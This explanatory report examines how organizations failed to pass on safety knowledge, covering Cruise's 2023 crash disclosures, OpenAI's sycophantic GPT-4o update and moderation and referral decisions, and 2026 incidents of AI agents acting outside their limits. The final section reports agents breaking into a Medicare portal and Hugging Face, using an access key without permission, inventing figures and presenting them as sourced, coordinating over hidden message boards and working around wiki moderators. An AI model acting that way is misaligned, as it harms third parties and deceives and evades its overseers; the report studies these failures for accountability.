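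Managers spent the first hours dealing with the press. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, but it ended before the dragging. A longer video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody knew because the system notified staff only when it had processed all the car's data, more than four hours later.

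Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, was the first to work out that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in the emergency Slack channel, which had 77 employees in it at the time. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood answered, "I believe so". Luu reproduces the exchange in detailed published notes on the investigation.

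More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where participants discussed the movement. During the meeting, the chief operating officer told the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and five other leaders about the movement on Slack. Vogt replied by suggesting they simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful".

| Group | Earliest firm evidence that members knew | What still went wrong |
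|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 3:45 a.m., Wood's message | Wood did not mention the dragging when he briefed regulators |
| Executives | 6:25 a.m., the chief operating officer's message | They did not check what regulators had heard |
| Communications | The 6:45 a.m. leadership meeting | Staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped at once |
| Legal | 9:05 a.m., a meeting to prepare for NHTSA | The chief legal officer says he learned around noon, and the paralegal writing the NHTSA report did not know |
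| Government affairs | The 6 a.m. crisis meeting | A vice president says she first noticed the movement while showing the video to a city official |

The two early meetings had 109 individual attendees between them, plus staff in five conference rooms. This is the best measure of how widely the news had spread before Cruise met any regulator, but some of those present may not have been listening. The vice president in the table was on the list for the 6 a.m. meeting. Similarly, more than 100 employees opened the database that held the contractor's photographs, but nobody can tell which of them looked at the pictures.

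At 6:45 a.m. senior leaders discussed whether to correct the company's public statement and decided against it. One participant said they feared losing credibility if they edited a statement they had already agreed on. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, a line drafted before they knew it was inaccurate. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published versions of it.

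### What officials saw and heard on 3 October

Cruise planned to play regulators the full 45-second video and then answer questions. Employees said the video would speak for itself.

| Time | Officials | What Cruise showed | Whether the dragging came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transport adviser | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Part of the video, which kept cutting out | No |
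| 11:30 a.m. | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| 12:30 p.m. | Public Utilities Commission, by phone | Nothing; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times | Yes, because officials noticed it and asked |

Cruise's staff met to prepare for NHTSA's questions about the dragging. According to notes of the meeting, the deputy general counsel thought the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly" and that Cruise would have to explain why the car had moved. The staff chose to show the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

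At the meeting, Wood played the video from his home computer. It kept freezing or going blank, and he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. An NHTSA official asked whether the car's sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian. Wood said yes, although Exponent later found that the software had neither classified nor tracked the woman after the car hit her. Nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

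NHTSA had emailed that morning to ask how the car had moved "following impact" and whether its systems could tell that someone was trapped. A truthful answer to the first question would have included the dragging. Employees still complained later that the agency could have asked more questions.

The DMV, which licensed Cruise's driverless cars, says it saw a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remember showing the full video. A forensic examination of Wood's computer couldn't establish which version was played. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video but that a poor connection may have disrupted the end. Cruise's chief legal officer was also there, but he says he was watching the officials' reactions and left without knowing about the dragging.

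When the video worked properly that afternoon, city officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the video before. One said seeing the car move again was like a "jolt of lightning". Colleagues who had attended earlier meetings hadn't warned them.

This meeting is good evidence that Cruise's plan could have informed regulators. It also makes what happened after the earlier meetings harder to excuse, because staff knew the connection had failed. A lawyer who had been in the NHTSA meeting told a colleague on Slack that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected questions once the agency had the full video. In their notes, staff marked the question about the car's later movement as "not discussed".

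### How the written reports left out the dragging

A standing order from NHTSA required Cruise to report such a crash within a day and update the report after 10 and 30 days. The order called for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

Cruise gave the job to a paralegal who didn't know about the dragging. On 3 October, as the DMV meeting began, he sent a draft to the communications director and two lawyers, both of whom had attended the NHTSA briefing. Staff revised the wording so that the Nissan "deflected" the woman instead of "launching" her, but nobody discussed whether to mention the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., an hour after it had sent NHTSA the video.

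The paralegal was in the same position as employee A, who signs a false certificate in good faith. But at least one lawyer who worked on the draft knew both what was in it and what had happened, so a court wouldn't need to combine different employees' knowledge to find that Cruise knew the report was incomplete.

The 10-day report is a better example of fragmented knowledge. The paralegal asked three colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal thought he meant that there was no news about the incident either, checked the incident database, and filed a report that said there were no updates. Cruise required someone else to review the report only if the paralegal decided that something had changed. The report didn't mention the dragging, although Forbes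 had already published a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman.

The 30-day report finally disclosed the dragging, after General Motors pressed Cruise's chief legal officer to look into it. He had not reviewed either of the earlier reports. One of the lawyers from the NHTSA briefing still thought the report didn't need to mention the dragging, because an upcoming recall notice would cover it.

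### Joining facts and passing them on

Cruise mostly failed to tell regulators something it already knew, whereas General Motors, before 2012, failed to connect the facts it had. Anyone who watched the whole video could see what had happened, and Cruise could have disclosed it in one sentence.

News of the crash reached Cruise's engineers, executives, lawyers and press officers within hours, so better internal communication would have helped Cruise less than it would have helped General Motors. Having so many people informed may even have made matters worse, because each could assume that somebody else would tell the regulators. Quinn Emanuel wrote that there was "no captain of the ship". It recommended that a senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report, which would make those two people responsible for its contents.

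The law is simpler in such cases too. Under ordinary imputation, Cruise arguably knew about the dragging as soon as Wood did. There was also less room to argue about when Cruise had to report, because the deadline ran from the crash rather than from a decision that a defect existed. Its employees' knowledge affected only what the report should have contained.

Still, the two kinds of failure can overlap. The paralegal and the employees who briefed the city officials lacked a fact that colleagues could have quickly told them. They would have learned it if they had asked what happened after the impact, which required no technical insight.

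### What the omissions cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, both because it thought the cars might be unsafe around pedestrians and because Cruise's silence had made it harder for the department to judge their safety. The DMV said it had learned of the car's later movement from another government agency. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 of its automated driving systems.

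In December the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

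That November, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, intending to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation. Cruise admitted the charge in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It had to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. The fine was far less than the $900 million that Cruise's parent, General Motors, had forfeited under its own agreement with the department.

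The chief executive and a co-founder resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). The article also reported a settlement of at least $8 million with the injured woman.

### Did anyone mean to mislead the regulators?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise employees intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a crime that requires an intent that sounds corrupt, which seems to contradict that finding.

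They agree on most of the facts. The prosecutors accepted that Cruise had tried to show NHTSA the video, that technical problems had prevented the agency from seeing the dragging, and that Cruise had sent the full video the same day. They based the charge on the written report, which Cruise also failed to correct 10 days later.

The timing supports Quinn Emanuel, because someone trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA would be unlikely to send the agency a video of it an hour before filing a false report. The firm also thought it implausible that Cruise would show the video to one agency and hide it from another, since agencies talk to each other. NHTSA didn't open its formal investigation until 16 October, after Cruise had filed both incomplete reports, although employees could have expected one. Luu adds that the behaviour the investigators condemned is normal in the technology industry,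 and probably more open than that of most big companies in it. If so, employees may honestly have thought that handing over a video was enough.

But Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview any regulators. Some of its evidence also counts against its conclusion. Employees heard second-hand that a colleague had expressed relief after the DMV meeting, saying something like "we dodged a bullet". The firm answered, correctly, that relief afterwards doesn't prove an earlier plan to deceive. But it does suggest that at least one person understood the DMV had missed something important and was content to leave it that way.

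Another difficulty is that the lawyer who had noticed the video cut out before NHTSA saw the dragging later wrote that Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video at their meeting. He wrote this after the DMV suspended the permits, in a draft explanation for staff of why the first report had omitted the dragging. He may have forgotten his message of three weeks earlier, and Cruise never used the draft, but it shows how easily someone at Cruise could come to say the company had shown the full video when it had only tried to.

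The admission doesn't establish whose intention it was. Cruise accepted responsibility as part of a deal with prosecutors, so they never had to prove to a jury that a particular employee meant to influence the investigation. Intent to influence may also be broader than the intent Quinn Emanuel was looking for. An employee who wanted NHTSA to concentrate on the Nissan could have meant to influence the agency without planning to hide the video from it.

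The evidence of concealment is much stronger for what Cruise told the public. Its leaders knew by 6:45 a.m. that the car had dragged the woman, and they decided not to say so. An employee summarized their position as not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". The head of communications later justified this by saying the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That might excuse silence, but Cruise's staff were still telling reporters that afternoon that the car had stopped immediately.

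## Chatbot companies: warnings held by testers, safety teams and moderation systems

The warnings that reach a chatbot company are usually weaker than the Cruise video, which showed anyone who watched all of it that the car had dragged a woman. A tester dislikes how a new model talks, a program scores a message for signs of self-harm, or an investigator has to guess whether a stranger's violent conversations are fantasy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, received all three kinds of warning in 2025. It has published an account of a faulty update that April, but much of what outsiders know about a teenager's suicide the same month, and about a school shooting in 2026, comes from people who are suing the company.

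### The update that felt "slightly off"

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. The update combined several changes, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The danger in the Cobalt also came from a combination of things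 that looked acceptable separately.

OpenAI did test the combined model. Its standard tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

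A few experienced testers had a bad feeling about the update, but it had done well in automated tests and user trials. OpenAI decided to release it, and later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let those results outweigh the testers' concerns.

The testers' doubts reached whoever approved the launch, so this wasn't really a silo, but some of what OpenAI knew was fragmented. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying how users come to rely on a chatbot emotionally. Nobody had turned this work into a test that a model had to pass before launch, so a tester with a vague complaint had no measurement to support it.

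The closest parallel at General Motors is its 2005 decision to class stalling as an inconvenience that didn't justify a recall. The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and didn't cover complaints about a model's manner. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's personality or other behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

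OpenAI corrected its mistake far faster than General Motors did. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It moved quickly partly because software is easy to replace, and partly because the company did not argue for long about whether the problem was real.

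Its account omits how many testers objected, how strongly they objected and who made the decision. A company explaining a mistake also has some incentive to understate the warnings it received.

### What the software recorded about Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI released the faulty update two weeks after his death, so it can't have contributed. His parents sued the company that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that his decline followed "a predictable pattern that OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped".

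According to the lawsuit, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Its confidence was above 50 percent for 181 of those messages and above 90 percent for 23.

On this account, a program held the warning, and the figures don't show that any employee read his messages while he was alive. The software could have ended the conversations or passed them to a person. The parents allege that OpenAI had the technology to do both and already used it to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

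OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in a court filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* reports that OpenAI had earlier said its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a conversation is, and that the company doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

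These replies mostly concern what caused the death and don't explain what OpenAI's systems did with the 377 flags. The 100 referrals may even help the parents' case a little, because a chatbot that repeatedly tells someone to seek help has in some sense repeatedly detected that he needs it.

The total also makes the flags look stronger than they were. More than half had confidence scores of 50 percent or lower, and only about 6 percent scored above 90. On the day he died, Adam sent a photograph directly connected with his plans, and his parents say that it scored 0 percent for self-harm risk, Courthouse News reports. Someone who had read the earlier conversations would probably have understood the photograph at once, but the moderation system seems to have scored it without them.

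If so, a single system held months of related messages from one person and never detected what they meant together. A widow's lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University similarly alleges that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" in the accused gunman's messages, or that it was not designed to recognize such a threat.

### Whether an automated flag is company knowledge

Ordinary imputation treats what an employee knows as known by the company. A moderation program isn't an employee, so under this rule its scores don't give the company knowledge unless an employee reads them. *Intel v. Sulyma* concerned unread disclosures, and *New York Times v. Sullivan* concerned a newspaper's own files. Neither case involved software, but both suggest that a prosecutor who had to prove that OpenAI actually knew of Adam's danger would need more than the flags.

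Still, a flag differs somewhat from an old story in a newspaper's files, because OpenAI had software that looked for exactly these messages, and somebody must have decided what would happen when it found them. That decision can be careless or worse even if the person who made it never heard of Adam. Judge Tatel's reasoning about reckless systems in the Science Applications case fits well here. If staff knew that suicidal people were confiding in ChatGPT and still let the highest scores lead to no action, a jury might well find the company reckless.

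Wilful blindness fits less well, because installing a detector is nearly the opposite of avoiding the facts. Choosing not to send the results to a person could count if someone did it so that they could deny knowledge later, but the published figures contain no sign of that motive.

If a court extended the collective knowledge doctrine to software, OpenAI would "know" everything that hundreds of millions of people typed. It would also "know" that Adam's last photograph was harmless, because its records include the score of 0 percent as well as the scores above 90. The mistaken 2001 report on the switch raised the same problem at General Motors, since the doctrine would count errors in a company's records as knowledge.

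Counting every flag as knowledge would also create a practical problem, because a company that looked for suicidal users would face more liability than a competitor that did not. Constructive knowledge avoids most of this problem because it covers what a careful company would have found. A firm that never looked could then be as liable as one that looked and did nothing.

Whether the flags gave OpenAI actual knowledge may not matter much to the Raines' case. They are suing for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, and don't have to prove a guilty state of mind as a prosecutor would. They can use the flags to argue that the danger was foreseeable and that OpenAI could have detected it cheaply. The most defensible view seems to be that an unread flag is evidence of what a company should have known, and becomes actual knowledge only when a person reads it.

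### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

This time, employees reviewed the flagged conversations, and OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. The evidence for what happened in between varies in quality.

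| Claim | Status | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detected the account in June 2025 and banned it without telling the police | Admitted | Whether the conversations justified a call |
| Van Rootselaar went on using ChatGPT through a second account | Admitted | Whether OpenAI should have noticed; it says it learned of the account only after the shooting |
| About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police | Reported by the Wall Street Journal, citing company sources | How many of them wanted to |
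| Investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police | Alleged in lawsuits | How the recommendation fits OpenAI's view that the case fell below its threshold |
| The global affairs team overruled the investigators | Alleged in lawsuits | OpenAI denies that the head of that team took part |

Accounts differ on how many employees wanted to call the police. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, which summarizes the newspaper's report, says that about a dozen debated it. The mother of a badly wounded girl wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 12 of his employees had "advocated" a call, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). The plaintiffs now refer to two employees who reviewed the account and recommended contacting the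 Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The first and last accounts are consistent if only some of the dozen favoured a call. The mother may have counted everyone in the debate as a supporter.

In each of these versions, the people at OpenAI who discussed the account in June 2025 talked about whether to call, so knowledge wasn't fragmented inside the company.

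OpenAI says the conversations didn't meet its threshold for a referral, which was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm that represents the families, quotes this rule and the company's reason for caution. The company said frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived at their homes unannounced. This concern is legitimate, because many people type violent stories and fantasies into a chatbot and most presumably never hurt anyone.

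But OpenAI had set the threshold itself. After the attack, one of its executives said in a letter that the company "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if it found the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The same conversations would lead to a referral under the new policy, so it's hard to blame the old decision on missing facts. In April 2026 Altman apologized for not alerting the police.

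The old threshold had another weakness, because it depended on whether a user's conversations were alarming enough by themselves. OpenAI knew only what Van Rootselaar typed. Other people knew her in other ways, and OpenAI has relied on this in court. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials whose evidence matters are in British Columbia. A warning too weak for OpenAI to act on might have meant more to one of them. Knowledge may therefore have been fragmented between organizations, and OpenAI could have helped to combine it by making a phone call.

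It is much less certain that a call would have prevented the shooting. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the provincial government claims in its lawsuit that a call "could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI answers that Van Rootselaar's use fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that she never mentioned the school. These figures partly weaken OpenAI's defence, because the first average extends four months past the ban, so she seems to have kept using ChatGPT heavily after OpenAI had decided that she shouldn't.

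The second account is the part of the story most like General Motors before 2012. A user had alarmed some employees, and OpenAI's computers held her new conversations, but according to the company nobody connected the two until after the shooting. OpenAI's ban had closed her first account without keeping her off ChatGPT. The magazine Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had also advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

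Provincial officials also complain that OpenAI's representatives didn't mention the flagged conversations when they met the day after the attack, Particle.news reports. If the representatives knew about the conversations, this looks like concealment, at least briefly. But they may not have known, like the two Cruise employees who went to brief city officials without having seen the video. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police about the account after the attack.

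### Who decided not to call the police

The central allegation in thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 is that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team wanted to alert the police, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim to know it first-hand.

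Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. He also denied that political or public relations factors affect such decisions. In the statement that Bond quotes, Kwon didn't name the person who made the decision or address whether the investigators had recommended a call.

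The answer matters a good deal for blame. If the investigators weighed the evidence and judged the risk too low, they made a mistake that careful people could make. If a public relations team overruled them to protect the company's image, its members put other people at risk for the company's benefit. The answer matters much less for deciding what OpenAI knew, because ordinary imputation would attribute the knowledge of any of these people to the company.

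Either way, OpenAI accepted a risk that it had looked at, and General Motors did something similar with the stalls in 2005. The engineers who dismissed the stalls didn't know that the airbags failed too, but the people at OpenAI who read conversations about gun violence knew the worst possible outcome and thought it unlikely, or at least not imminent. Better internal reporting wouldn't have changed that decision, though it might have caught the second account.

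Information seems to have travelled fairly well inside OpenAI on both occasions when people were involved. In one case, a program's warning reached investigators and then a wider group, who argued about it. In the other, two months earlier, the testers' unease reached the people deciding on a launch, and complaints from users led to a reversal within days. Neither case shows what is normal at the company, since outsiders mostly hear about ignored warnings. But the two cases give little support to the idea that AI companies fail because their teams don't talk to each other. The Raine flags fit that idea better, and there the gap was apparently between a program and the staff.

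Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the problem is that the people who check the safety systems also make money from them. He was talking about the whole industry and, as far as has been reported, had no direct part in the June 2025 decision. His point applies best to the threshold, because OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether a case met it, and answered to no outside body if it judged wrongly.

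### The lawsuits in December 2026

By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, from survivors, victims' families, the province and the school district. All are before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in federal court in California. The families' lawyers preferred California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000.

On 18 November OpenAI asked Corley to dismiss them all. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, and that it had no duty to tell the police. It also argued that ChatGPT is a "dynamic" online service, not a product, which would defeat the product defect claims. One plaintiff had relied on a California rule that requires therapists to protect people other than their patients. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, Infobae reports.

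General Motors clearly had a duty to report a safety defect, and the difficult question was when it knew of one. Several people at OpenAI knew about the account, so the harder question there is whether the law required them to act. If it didn't, the plaintiffs could prove everything they allege about the June 2025 discussion and still lose the claim that depends on that duty. OpenAI isn't a therapist, as it says, but the comparison is less far-fetched than it sounds because the company employed people to read users' conversations and decide whether to warn the police.

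On 3 December Corley refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation, a US law on stored communications and Canadian privacy law. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and she allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making weapons. She set 8 December as the date for publicly filing the complaints without their other redactions, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

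The conversations should help to show whether OpenAI's reading of its threshold was reasonable, but they can't show who argued for what inside the company. The plaintiffs would need internal messages or sworn testimony for that, and they may never get them in California, because OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia. Corley set a hearing on that request for 17 December.

The Raine case is in a California state court, and in late 2026 Hindustan Times still counted it among the lawsuits facing OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026 and mentions a coordinated group of product liability claims over the model's behaviour. Eight US states have also sued over harm to users, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI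 Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

Nearly all of these are civil cases, in which a company can lose even if no one there had a guilty mind. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. If he brings charges that require proof of knowledge, a court may have to decide whether a company can know the contents of messages that only its software had processed.

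## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026, and when a duty to report begins

In 2026 several AI companies found that their agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. An agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser and take many steps without a person approving each one. Its software usually records what it did, and often the reasoning it wrote out. A company's servers can therefore hold a detailed record of a break-in before any employee knows about it.

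### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

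OpenAI's security team found the incident during a review of billions of agent runs, which the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email until the next afternoon. On 15 September the agency confirmed that the portal was vulnerable and took it offline.

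The damage was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". It also reports that the prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to "understand more of the facts", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Kwon conceded that a warning based on partial information would have been better. General Motors staff had also wanted a complete explanation before they announced the recall.

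The extra month OpenAI waited for the facts may not have made its warning accurate. In the email, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). If both descriptions cover the same files, the email was wrong about the credentials.

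Services Australia was cautious too. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The agency's security chief said his staff had focused on verifying and containing the problem, and he planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the agency's agreement. When an organization waits to be sure before speaking, that is therefore only weak evidence that it wants to hide something. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

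The two parts of OpenAI's delay need different explanations. For about eight weeks, no employee is known to have had any of the facts, so colleagues had nothing to combine, and someone could have learned the facts just by reading the log. From 12 August, the security team knew enough to send a warning without learning more from other departments.

### How long other incidents stayed private

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders heard |
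|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September, the public on 24 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI: unauthorized use of an exposed access key | By 25 May | 25 May | The public on 16 September |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July |
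| Google: three companies | May | By September | The public by late September |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. There is less evidence about Google. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May.

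The same report describes the Google incident as the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems. That seems to be wrong, because Anthropic's breaches began a month earlier. Such mistakes are easy to make because companies disclosed the incidents late and out of order. In May, a developer could not have learned from its competitors whether its own near miss was unusual. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

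In September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, including some of the dates when it discovered the problems. In the case in the table, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used an access key without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented some and presented them as coming from the requested source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery date as 25 May, 114 days before the report was published. An earlier report would have shown other developers what to look for, though nothing suggests it would have prevented harm in this case.

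### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI worked out its agents' role a week after the attack ended and told Hugging Face the same day. Hugging Face had noticed the attack much sooner. According to sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its agents were involved.

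Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. Each company had part of the information, and they connected the two incidents by comparing what they had found.

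OpenAI's staff had received several earlier signs that agents were getting out of hand:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, after an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a test in which agents were using such a board. They advised that the test didn't need to stop.
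- On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system. They shut it down and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." Yet responders had identified the board a week earlier, and another team had seen one in May. Knowledge at General Motors was similarly fragmented before 2012.

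But it doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June when they knew that the agents were communicating and moving through the network. They may have misjudged the risk because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signals and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

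OpenAI is also the only source for what leaders knew. It let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, but their agreement did not cover how the company detected or investigated the incident.

### A break-in or a research finding

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within a day of identifying it, but handled another episode differently. Its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, where they exchanged messages. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

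The researchers who uncovered the posts noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after the wiki had visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses. They inferred that employees had seen the activity and shut it down, according to Fortune (2026). The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how senior those employees were. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* recounts a separate Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

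OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters published its story. It said it had treated the Hugging Face episode as a security incident and the wiki as an example of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals or limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* treats the distinction as real because an attack on a company harms a third party in a way that unwanted posts on an abandoned site may not.

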